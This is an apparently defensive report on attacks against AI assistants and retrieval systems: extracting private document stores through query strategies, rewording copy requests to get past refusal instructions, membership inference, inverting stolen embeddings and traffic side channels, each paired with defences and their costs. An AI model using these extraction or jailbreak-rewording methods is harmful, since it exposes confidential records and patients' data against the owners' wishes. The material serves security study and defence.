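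Approved lists work at two levels. An administrator can decide which plugins employees may connect, which keeps out unknown makers but doesn't stop an approved plugin from relaying planted text. *ClawGuard*, Zhao and colleagues' system, adds a list for each task. Before the assistant calls any tool, the system works out from the user's request which tools, files and internet addresses the task needs, and asks the user to confirm them. It then enforces this policy by checking each call against the list. The share of attacks that failed rose from 62% to 89.5% in one collection of poisoned MCP tools and from 76% to 94% in the other. The method relies on users reading what they confirm, and the "Always Allow" habit suggests that many will not.

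### What MCP's specification requires

The firmest new security rules in the current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, concern credentials. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must store each credential with the identity of the service that issued it and never use it with another service. If a server switches to another login service, the client must register again. When a login response names its issuer, the client must check that name before continuing. These rules make it harder for an attacker to trick a client into giving one service's credentials to another.

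The specification demands much less to address plugins that mislead the model. Tools can carry labels that mark them as, for example, only reading data or being able to delete it. The plugin's maker writes these labels, so clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. The project's maintainers add in Model Context Protocol (2026) that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session, which a label on one tool cannot express. Authentication through OAuth is still optional, as Padilla notes. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), therefore puts much of the burden on the developers who implement the protocol, and also calls for clearer specifications.

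The changes in the July version don't require a client to ask the user again when a tool's description changes. A client can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, but the server sends those notices, so the server's maker, if dishonest, can leave them out.

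## Copying a private document store by asking it questions

An attacker can get at private documents by asking an assistant questions, as any customer would. Most of the attacks described so far needed planted text or a badly built plugin, but this one needs neither. Suppose a software company gives its paying customers a support chatbot that answers from internal fault reports and repair notes. Customers can't open those files, but every reply draws on a few passages from them. A competitor who buys a subscription can ask hundreds of questions, save the replies and end up with much of the collection.

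Real products have leaked this way. In 2024, Zhenting Qi and colleagues extracted stored text from 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with at most two questions each, according to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a study that found leaks in 618 of 1,331 such chatbots, exposing 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records.

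### The attacker's two tasks

To copy a store, the attacker has to make the search return documents they haven't seen yet and make the model repeat them closely. In He and colleagues' framework, each query therefore combines text that steers the search (the retrieval trigger) with a request to repeat whatever the search returns (the extraction instruction). If the model would refuse that request, the attacker also rewords it to get past the refusal (the jailbreak operator).

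He and colleagues count a document as copied if its normalised edit distance from the text in the reply is at most 0.1. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one text into the other, and normalising divides that number by the length of the text. A copy with a corrected typo passes this test, but a summary does not.

The attacks of 2024 were simple. Zeng and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad*, combined random web text with a plain request to repeat the context. Zhenting Qi's team used questions from a public collection instead of web text. When He and colleagues added one sentence to the developer's instructions telling the model not to disclose its documents, neither attack copied anything from systems running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini. They still copied 8% and 18% of the store from a system running DeepSeek-V3.

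Rewording the copying request overcame that precaution. In SECRET, an attack developed by He and colleagues, one language model rewrites the request, another scores the target's replies, and the process repeats until a version works. This took fewer than 16 queries on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every early attempt, so the team started from a version that had worked on Gemini, and Claude then refused only 7.7% of queries. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the attacks below were also tried only on models of that age or older. Current models may refuse more often.

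### How much of a store random questions would reach

Even if the model repeats everything it receives, the attacker still has to reach all the documents. Suppose the store holds N documents and each query returns K of them at random. The chance that one query misses a particular document is 1 − K/N, and the chance that n queries all miss it is (1 − K/N)^n. The share of the store that the attacker can expect to reach is therefore:

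1 − (1 − K/N)^n

If a store holds 1,000 documents and each query returns five at random, 200 queries will retrieve an expected 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, of the documents. The queries return 1,000 documents in total, but many are repeats, so 37% of the store never appears. Repeats become more frequent as the attack continues, so another 200 queries would add only 23 percentage points.

Real retrieval is less favourable to the attacker than random retrieval would be, because a document on an unusual subject may never be retrieved unless someone asks about that subject. Some attackers' queries are also much more alike than they look, partly because every query contains the same copying request, which pulls their embeddings towards each other.

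*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) presents the most efficient copying attack published so far and tests it on five stores of 1,000 documents each. The table compares the number of queries the attack needed to copy half of each store with the number the formula gives for random retrieval.

| Contents of the store | Passages per query | Queries if retrieval were random | Queries SNAPRAG needed |
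|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 3 | 231 | 997 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 138 | 942 |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 138 | 453 |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 69 | 219 |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 69 | 208 |

SNAPRAG needed three to seven times as many queries as the formula gives. Failed copying explains little of the difference. Coşğun and colleagues repeated the attack on the mixed store with a copier that returned every retrieved passage, and they still needed 412 queries.

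### Choosing the next question

Attackers can reduce repeats by using what they have already copied to choose the next query. The SECRET attack starts by sending random snippets from a source such as Wikipedia. When a snippet retrieves a new document, the attack mixes that document's content with a little outside text to find similar ones. When it stops finding new documents, it goes back to random snippets. On a store of medical conversations used by GPT-4o mini, random snippets alone copied 32.5% of the documents, while the full method copied 54.2%.

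In their main test, He and colleagues used a store of 1,000 of these medical conversations. The system retrieved ten for each query, and the model had a developer's instruction not to disclose them. After 300 queries, SECRET had copied 34% of the store when the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 46% to 49% with the other three models. Retrieving ten conversations at random each time would have covered 95% of the store, so even this attack mostly retrieved the same conversations again.

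SNAPRAG takes a passage it has copied and swaps words in it until its embedding has moved away from those of the original passage and earlier queries. It sends the most unusual versions as queries first. It doesn't need to know the target's embedding model because it uses a different one on the attacker's own computer. With 2,000 queries, it copied 68.5% to 79.3% of each of the three stores that returned three or five passages at a time. With 1,000 queries, it copied 92.1% and 96.9% of the two stores that returned ten.

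These figures look much better than SECRET's, but Coşğun and colleagues use a looser definition of a copy. They count a document as copied if its overlap with the stolen text scores above 0.5 out of 1, based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Their targets also ran on small open models with three to eight billion parameters.

A third attack, *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026), extracts keywords from the replies, groups them into topics and estimates how common each topic is in the store. It then gives less weight to topics it has already asked about often and picks new ones that are far apart in meaning. A small language model turns these into a natural question, and the attack adds the copying request.

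ALDEN sent 250 queries that each returned three passages, so it could have received at most 750. It obtained between 574 and 711 different passages from collections of medical conversations, Enron emails and synthetic financial documents, in tests against Llama 2, Qwen2 and ChatGPT-4. *Pirates of the RAG*, the best earlier attack in most of these tests, obtained 385 to 609. Lyu and colleagues do not give the size of the stores, so the share of each store that ALDEN copied is unknown. The stores probably held many more than 1,000 passages, because random retrieval from a store of that size would have returned only about 528 different ones. The paper also reports totals of up to 1,714 leaked passages, including repeats. This exceeds the maximum of 750, so it is unclear how the team counted.

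Attacks are hard to compare across papers when each paper uses its own stores, models and measures. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), a team led by a different Qi, therefore ran six attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. The stores held medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models wrote the answers. The team compared the costs of the attacks at 200 queries each.

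Qi and colleagues mainly measured the search by the share of retrieved passages that were new, not the share of the store copied. When a language model wrote "random" sentences as queries, only 12% of the passages were new, because the same prompt kept producing similar sentences. The best attack, DGEA, computes strings of tokens whose embeddings lie far from everything already copied, and 61% of its passages were new. But it did much worse when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's. Most attacks also avoided queries similar to documents they had copied, but not queries similar to their own earlier ones. Correcting this improved all six attacks, and the best result rose to 72%.

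### Attacks that use only harmless-looking questions

A request to repeat the context verbatim is easy to recognise, so some attackers collect facts from ordinary answers instead. In IKEA, one of the six attacks in the benchmark, the attacker picks a topic word and asks a question that a curious user might ask. If the answer is useful, the attacker asks about related topics. If not, the attacker avoids that topic in future.

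Such questioning tends to stop turning up new documents. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a support chatbot like the one above. An attacker who follows up on the last answer may end up asking about another company's software, which the store doesn't cover. An attacker who builds questions from keywords in the answers keeps returning to the same fault.

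RAGCrawler, an attack by Yao and colleagues, records what it learns as a graph of things and the relations between them. For example, if the graph contains repairs for a login fault and a replication fault but none for a storage fault, RAGCrawler next asks about repairing the storage fault. Yao and colleagues prove that an attacker who always asked the question expected to reach the most new documents would, on average, reach at least 63% as many documents as one using the best possible strategy. A real attacker can't calculate the expected number of new documents without seeing the store, so RAGCrawler estimates it from how much the graph grows.

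With 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler reached an average of 66.8% of the documents across four collections and four language models. A document counts as reached if it was retrieved for a useful answer, even if the answer used only one sentence from it. When Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their own five stores, it reached 38% to 84% of the documents but copied at most 1% by their definition of copying.

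A paraphrased copy is worth much less to an attacker who wants a publisher's text, but it exposes a patient's diagnosis as fully as the original wording would. Facts can also be enough to imitate a service. Yao and colleagues built a substitute chatbot from the material they had collected, and its answers scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original's.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

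**Refusing suspect queries.** In the benchmark, a language model that read each query and rejected attempts at extraction stopped most attacks but not IKEA, whose questions look normal. Another detector, DataSentinel, caught the versions of SECRET written for GPT-4o mini and Gemini but missed those written for Claude and DeepSeek. It also flagged 96.1% of a public collection of complex but legitimate prompts, too many to be practical for a company.

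Coşğun and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, on the complete prompt and the reply. It blocked between 1% and 41% of SNAPRAG's queries, but the attack still copied 50.7% to 96.3% of the stores. The filter seems to have reacted mainly to the subject of the documents. It labelled half of what it blocked on the Wikipedia store as hate, and 80% of what it blocked on the biomedical store as specialised advice. Legitimate questions about the same passages would probably trigger it too.

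A company can also compare each reply with the retrieved passages and block close matches. SECRET evaded this check completely by having the model write the text in a slightly altered form that the attacker could easily reverse. The check would also block replies to honest users who want an exact quotation from a contract or a manual.

**Relevance thresholds.** A relevance threshold drops passages whose similarity to the query is too low, even if they are among the K closest. In the benchmark, this reduced DGEA's share of new passages from 61% to 24%, because its strings of tokens resemble no real document. IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, presumably because the threshold removed more repeats than new passages. A stricter threshold stopped nearly all the attacks but also removed many passages that honest users needed. When He and colleagues set a threshold that excluded about half of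 the relevant documents, SECRET still copied 24.6% of the store in its first 100 queries, compared with 25.5% to 30.4% without a threshold.

He and colleagues had a second model summarise the retrieved documents before the answering model saw them. This cut the share of the store that SECRET copied from 45.5% to zero, but it also made answers to normal questions worse. When GPT-5.4 compared answers with and without this step, it picked the summary-based ones only 19.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Rephrasing the documents instead reduced quality less, with those answers picked 37.1% of the time, but SECRET still copied 36.7% of the store.

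Qi and colleagues also found summaries effective against copying. On a Vietnamese medical collection, the overlap between replies and retrieved passages fell from 100% to 4% for one attack and from 99% to 13% for another. However, Lyu and colleagues report that summarising barely reduced the number of passages ALDEN obtained. They note that sensitive details often survive the rewording, which may explain the disagreement. The summaries tested by He and colleagues still scored 0.911 for similarity in meaning to the originals, so summarising protects an author's wording much better than private information such as a patient's details.

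**Rate limits.** None of these teams reports testing a rate limit, but their query counts give an idea of what one could achieve. SNAPRAG took so long to prepare each query that it sent fewer than one a minute on average, so a per-minute limit would not slow it down. A daily limit of 20 questions, however, would increase the time it needs to copy half of a 1,000-document store from about one day to between 10 and 50 days.

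A daily query limit protects larger stores much more. With 100,000 documents, an attacker would need about 13,900 queries to reach half the store even if each query returned five documents at random, which would take nearly two years at 20 queries a day. An attacker who only wants the documents on one subject needs far fewer, and membership inference may take only a few questions about one record. The attacker can also open several accounts. Honest users would notice the limit mainly on days when they have many questions, for example when an engineer is working through a serious fault. Price is a weaker obstacle, since processing the text needed to copy half of one of SNAPRAG's stores would cost $33 to $60 at October 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra.

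### Checking access rights at retrieval

All these defences try to limit what a user can extract from documents the system has already made available to them. If the user has no right to a document, the system should not retrieve it.

Suppose a company puts its staff handbook and its salary records in the same store and tells the model to discuss salaries only with the personnel department. When another employee asks about pay, the search may still place salary records in the model's context, and they then stay private only if the model follows the instruction. SECRET overcame this kind of instruction on all four models. If the search covers only files that the employee may open, the salary records never reach the model, and no question can make it repeat them. He and colleagues also suggest that future systems may need stronger authorisation at retrieval.

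Checking permissions during a search only works if each passage keeps the permissions of the file it came from and the store updates them when they change. The search must also run with the rights of the person asking. Assistants often connect to a store through a single service account that can read everything, and a check on that account's rights would let every passage through. Whether the check happens before or after passages are selected also matters for honest users. If the system picks the five closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, an employee may get an empty answer even though a permitted passage ranked sixth.

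Access checks limit retrieval to documents the user may read, but they do not stop the user from copying all of those documents. They also do not help when someone else's instructions control the assistant, as in EchoLeak, where Copilot read only material the employee was allowed to see.

The support chatbot is harder to protect, because every customer may ask about every fault. A permission check would approve each of the attacker's queries, since the company wants customers to have answers based on those documents. Checking one document at a time can't stop a customer from collecting them all. A daily limit can slow the copying, but the company should also choose what goes into the store on the assumption that a patient customer will eventually read it. Old fault reports, for instance, may contain customers' names, passwords and network details that the chatbot doesn't need to explain a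 repair. If the company removes these before it builds the store, nobody can extract them with questions.

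## Testing for a record and recovering text from stored vectors

SNAPRAG needed between about 200 and 1,000 queries to copy half of a small document store. An attacker can use just five to 30 ordinary questions to find out whether the store contains a particular document. This attack, membership inference, works even on an assistant that never repeats a document's wording. Another attack, embedding inversion, bypasses the assistant and reconstructs text from stolen embeddings.

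### What the presence of a document reveals

In the earlier example of an addiction clinic, finding someone's record in the store reveals that they were a patient. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the presence of an internal policy or business record can likewise expose sensitive business intelligence. A draft contract with a takeover target would be an example. The technique also has legitimate uses, since a publisher could check whether a company has loaded its articles into a store without a licence.

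The attacker needs a copy of the document, because the questions come from its text. In the clinic example, this could be a letter sent to the wrong address. A paraphrase may be enough. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, gave the attacker only a paraphrased version, and their attacks still outperformed three earlier ones in many cases. However, they tested a slightly different use of retrieval, in which the system retrieves worked examples to guide the model.

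### Thirty questions about one document

The best-known version of the attack is the Interrogation Attack, which Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker asks questions that the assistant should be able to answer only if it has the document.

The attacker gives the document to a language model, which writes a one-sentence summary and 30 yes-or-no questions about details. A second model reads the document and produces the answer key. The attacker then sends the assistant 30 queries, each made up of the summary and one question. The summary steers the search towards the document, and the question tests whether the assistant has it in its context. The score is:

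score = (correct answers − λ × "don't know" answers) / 30

An assistant that can't answer a question at all probably doesn't have the document, so each "don't know" carries a penalty, λ, which the attacker chooses. In a made-up example with 30 questions and λ = 1, an assistant with the document might get 26 right, three wrong and not know one, for a score of (26 − 1)/30, or 0.83. An assistant without it might get 14 right, four wrong and not know 12, for a score of 0.07.

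The attacker decides what counts as a high score by running the same procedure on similar documents that are definitely not in the store. The attacker can then set the threshold so that, say, only 1% of these non-members score above it, which is a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of documents in the store (members) that score above the same threshold.

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of medical and scientific documents, with four open models of two to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each collection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 25.9% and 90.9% of the members, depending on the collection and the model. Preparing the questions and answers cost less than two cents per document.

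The attack makes mistakes when the assistant can answer the questions without the document. One of the paper's sample questions is whether spherical robots typically have a sealed outer shell, which a model might answer from its training data or a similar article. Short or very general documents are also hard to test because they don't contain enough distinctive details for 30 questions.

The questions are hard to filter out. A commercial detector, Lakera Guard, flagged 5% of them, compared with 12.6% of real patients' questions to a medical chatbot. GPT-4o, set up to recognise attempts to probe the context, flagged 1.2% of them, but it caught every query from an older attack that directly asked whether a passage was in the context.

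### Why average accuracy misleads

The attack's weakest result was 25.9%, in a test where its accuracy was 88.6%. Accuracy was much higher because Naseh and colleagues calculated it at a looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 10%, and on equal numbers of members and non-members. At that threshold, the attack found about 87% of the members.

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the store. The attack picks out 87 of them, but also 990 of the 9,900 others, so 92% of its positive results are wrong. At the 1% threshold, it picks out 26 members and 99 non-members, so 79% are wrong. Even with the best true-positive rate in the paper, about half of the positive results would be wrong.

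The attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already suspects that a particular person is in the store. If the attacker puts the chance at 50%, a positive result at the 1% threshold raises it to 96%, even in the weakest of the 12 tests.

Researchers also often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *ImpMIA* (2025) explains that the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with so many false positives that no attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues had already argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) for measuring attacks at very low false-positive rates, citing a well-known attack on trained models that found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

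### Five questions instead of thirty

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reran the Interrogation Attack with only five questions per document. Its AUC reached 0.93, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it found no members in 11 of 12 tests. Even requiring a perfect score on five yes-or-no questions wouldn't keep false positives below 1%, because an assistant that guessed every answer would get all five right about 3% of the time.

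Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, MEntA, sends five open questions that cover the beginning, middle and end of the document. It splits each reply into sentences and uses a small model to check whether the document supports each one. A reply counts as evidence of membership if the document supports at least one sentence, and "I don't know" counts against it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MEntA found 30.6% to 90.6% of the members. The Interrogation Attack achieved about the same range with 30 questions, although the two teams' systems differed. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off retrieval, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which shows that the signal came from the stored documents.

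A daily limit of 20 questions would slow copying considerably but would not stop an attack that needs five. Detection did not work well either. A GPT-4 filter caught 6% of MEntA's questions on two of the collections and 26% on the third. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes Mirabel, a defence that looks for queries unusually similar to a single document and hides that document from the model. The paper reports negligible harm to ordinary answers, but in Nguyen's tests Mirabel flagged 45% to 99% of MEntA's questions and 52% to 88% of harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to their test collections, where ordinary questions are often about one specific document. Employees also tend to ask about specific documents when they use a company's files.

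Access checks at retrieval are more promising, because the system should then answer as if records the user isn't allowed to see didn't exist. But they don't help when all users share one store, as with the support chatbot in the previous section. Nguyen and Naseh tested only public collections and small open models, so the rates they reported may not carry over to commercial products.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

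Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what any attacker can learn about one document, whatever method they use. The system adds randomness to its answers so that they would be almost as likely if any one document were missing. Formally, a system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two stores D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set O of possible outputs:

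Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often 0.0001 or less.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let O be all the outputs that would make the attacker say "this document is in the store". If the document is in the store, the probability of such an output is the true-positive rate. If it isn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, state the result:

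true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can find at most about 2.7% of the members. This limit also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee no filter can offer. But it rises quickly with ε. At the same false-positive rate, it reaches 100% when ε is about 4.6, and above that it no longer restricts the attacker.

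### What the guarantee costs in answer quality

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DP-KSA, one of the more efficient methods. It retrieves 80 documents and has the model answer the question separately from each one. It then counts the words in the 80 answers and, after adding random noise, releases the most frequent ones only if they are clearly more frequent than the rest. The model writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing the documents. Since each document affects only one of the 80 answers, no single document has much influence.

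Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from the standard Natural Questions collection, with Wikipedia as the document store. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 (3B) next to the limit from the formula. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| ε per answer | Most members an attacker can find at 1% false positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no retrieval) | 1% | 21.67 |
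| 1 | 2.7% | About the same as no retrieval, or worse |
| 2 | 7.4% | 22.55 |
| 8 | No limit | 25.18 |

At the setting that limits an attacker to 2.7%, the company gets little or no benefit from connecting its documents. An earlier method by Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, needed an ε of about 10 to outperform a model without retrieval.

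These figures are also for a single answer. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that the budgets add up over many questions. Five answers with ε = 1 each can add up to a total ε of 5, which is enough to remove the limit at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that applying Koga's method separately to 100 questions required a total ε of more than 1,000 to give useful answers.

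Wu and colleagues therefore gave each document its own budget, which the system draws on only when it uses that document. This let them answer 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and, in most tests, do better than without retrieval. On a store of conversations between doctors and patients, the AUC of the Interrogation Attack fell from about 0.6 to 0.5. The formula guarantees almost nothing at ε = 10, so this protection probably comes from the way the main version applies the budget. It makes a document unavailable after one use, so 29 of the attacker's 30 questions could not retrieve it. An honest user's follow-up question about the same document would fail for the same reason.

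Another approach spends the privacy budget once, to generate artificial documents that the assistant can then use for any number of questions. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) found that accuracy stayed constant however many questions users asked. But both this method and the one it was compared with failed on rare diseases that appeared in 30 or fewer documents. Differential privacy is designed to hide information found in only a few records, so it suits questions about many patients, such as which side effects are common, but not a doctor's question about one patient's allergies.

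Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that the formal guarantee is more than companies need. They multiply all embeddings by the same secret random matrix, which shortens them but roughly preserves their similarities. In their tests, the success rate of membership inference fell from between 28% and 99.6% to below 1%, and answers on one legal collection were almost as good as before. The drop is hard to explain, because an attacker who scores the assistant's answers should still succeed if the search still finds the right document and the assistant still answers correctly. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

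### From an embedding back to the text

All of these methods protect what the assistant says, but they don't help if someone steals the embeddings, for example from a vector database, the software that stores and searches them. Embedding models have no built-in way to turn embeddings back into text, so developers long assumed that a thief could do little with the numbers alone.

Morris and colleagues challenged this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their method, vec2text, starts with a model trained on millions of examples to guess a text from its embedding. The first guess is usually rough, so the attacker embeds it with the same model the victim used. A second model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats this until the guess's embedding stops getting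 closer to the stolen one. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts, roughly a sentence or two each, word for word.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) is the newest test of the method and covers embedding models that companies can buy today. Elaasar and Lopes tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters, using at most five rounds of correction. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

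| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (older open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but the texts and settings were different, so they don't show that embeddings have become safer. The older model was the hardest to invert in these tests. The health-related prompts were chatbot requests, not medical records, and many may have been easy to guess because they began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Most of the inexact reconstructions were probably still close in meaning, since average similarity to the originals was high for ordinary prose. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers survived, which would matter most for a patient's file.

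### What the thief needs

To use vec2text, an attacker must have the stolen embeddings, know which model produced them and be able to run their own texts through that model. Anyone can buy access to the commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes trained the two inversion models for OpenAI's embeddings in about 62 hours on five graphics cards. An attacker could then reuse the trained inversion models on any embeddings from the same embedding model.

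Keeping the embedding model secret is weak protection. The attack in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, described earlier, can often identify the model by questioning the assistant. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha and colleagues, presents vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any texts embedded by both. It learns to convert both models' embeddings into a shared intermediate form. During training, an embedding translated to the other model and back must match the original, and translated embeddings must be indistinguishable from real ones. A thief could therefore translate stolen embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one and try to recover the text from them. Any translation error would carry over to the recovered text.

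An attacker who steals a RAG system's database often gets the text without having to invert the embeddings. The system has to copy passages into the model's context, so many databases store the text next to its embedding. Inversion matters where embeddings are stored or sent without the text, for instance in a cache, in traffic between two services, or at an outside provider. It also matters when a company deletes the original text to comply with a privacy policy but keeps the embeddings because it considers them anonymous.

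### How far length, noise and encryption help

Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. In Morris's tests on OpenAI embeddings, one round of correction recovered 5.2% of texts of about 32 tokens and 1.4% of texts of about 81 tokens. Word overlap fell much less, from an F1 of 77 to 68. Splitting documents into longer passages therefore protects their exact wording better than their subject.

Adding random noise to embeddings makes inversion harder because the attacker's guesses then move towards a slightly wrong target. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) calls this a common defence. However, the search uses the same noisy embeddings, so too much noise makes it return the wrong passages. Yao, Rabbani and Li measured this effect with noise strong enough for a formal privacy guarantee. On European court cases, F1 fell from about 97 to between 51 and 55 with a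 small Llama model, and to about 85 or 86 with a larger Qwen model. They did not test inversion, so weaker noise might offer a better compromise.

Some defences disguise embeddings with a secret. One multiplies each embedding by a secret number, but this changes only its length, so an attacker can undo it by scaling every embedding back to a standard length, as *Shadow Queries* notes. A secret rotation, which turns all embeddings in the same way and so preserves their similarities, is better as long as it stays secret. In a test on 500 embeddings, *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that rotation reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 0.207 to 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that reversing it brought the overlap back to 0.215. The server needs the rotation to process each query, so an intruder who can read its configuration files can probably take the rotation too. Even without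 rotation, the overlap was low, which suggests that inversion was much less accurate in this test than on Elaasar and Lopes' short prompts.

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup if the key is kept elsewhere. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), vector databases typically offer this along with encrypted connections, access roles and access logs, but none of these controls operate at the level of the embeddings themselves. A conventional database has to decrypt embeddings to compare them, so an intruder who logs in with a valid account receives them in readable form. A company should therefore give embeddings the same access restrictions as the documents they came from.

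Some vector databases only mark a deleted embedding as removed and leave it in the index. *Ghost Vectors* showed that an attacker with access to the storage could still recover text from it. The paper proposes encrypting embeddings with a key that the system regularly replaces and destroys. Once the old key is gone, an attacker can no longer decrypt the deleted embeddings, even with a complete copy of the disk.

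## What traffic and timing reveal about a user's questions

Someone who can only watch an encrypted connection can still learn something about a user's questions from the size and timing of the data. The observer might be an internet provider, a government or a person on the same café Wi-Fi.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much traffic and timing reveal about a conversation's topic. They recorded encrypted replies from 28 models and trained classifiers to identify conversations about one sensitive topic.

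### How a classifier recognises a topic

Most assistants stream their replies, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a fixed amount to the size of each piece:

encrypted size = original size + constant

A long token makes a bigger packet than a short one, so the sequence of packet sizes depends on the wording of the reply. The gaps between packets vary too. Many services use speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) summarises a test of four speculative decoding methods. The attacker was right 24% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 2% for random guessing.

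McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to detect questions about whether money laundering is legal. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, and the researchers sent each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers were trained only on the packet sizes in each encrypted reply and the time between packets. Replies on one topic presumably share phrases and structure, which would make their sizes and timings similar. The researchers kept 20 versions of the question for testing, so a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the replies to particular questions.

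On the scale used to score the classifiers, 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The best classifier for Amazon's Nova Lite scored lowest, at 71.2%. Packet sizes revealed much more than timing, and classifiers that used timing alone averaged about 70%.

### Precision when the topic is rare

A real observer would be looking for a few conversations among many, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the classifiers' precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, a classifier could find 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those models, it could find half of the conversations with the same precision.

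These estimates extrapolate from a small test. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision was 100% when the classifier found 20% of the targets, but 10.5% when it found half. A single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce exactly that drop. That rate equals 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with 0.5 correct detections. The 100% figures therefore mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test too small to show how often it would raise them in practice. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

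The test was also easy because few random Quora questions resemble one about money laundering. Questions about tax fraud or banking rules would probably cause more false alarms. But an observer could collect more training data, which kept improving the results in a larger test on GPT-4o, or wait until the same person triggered several alarms.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to sort conversations into six categories, such as mathematics and writing code. Their classifier was right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was also right 97.7% of the time about which of ten models had written a reply, which would help an observer who needs a separate classifier for each model. But the test used only ten prompts per category, and every conversation belonged to one of the six categories.

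According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such an observer needs, in practice, a recording point on the network path and classifiers trained for each agent and provider. Even then, the answers are only probable. An internet provider or a government could meet these requirements much more easily than a stranger in a café.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

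OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose padding, which adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. The table shows how padding and two alternatives affected the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batching (five tokens at a time) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
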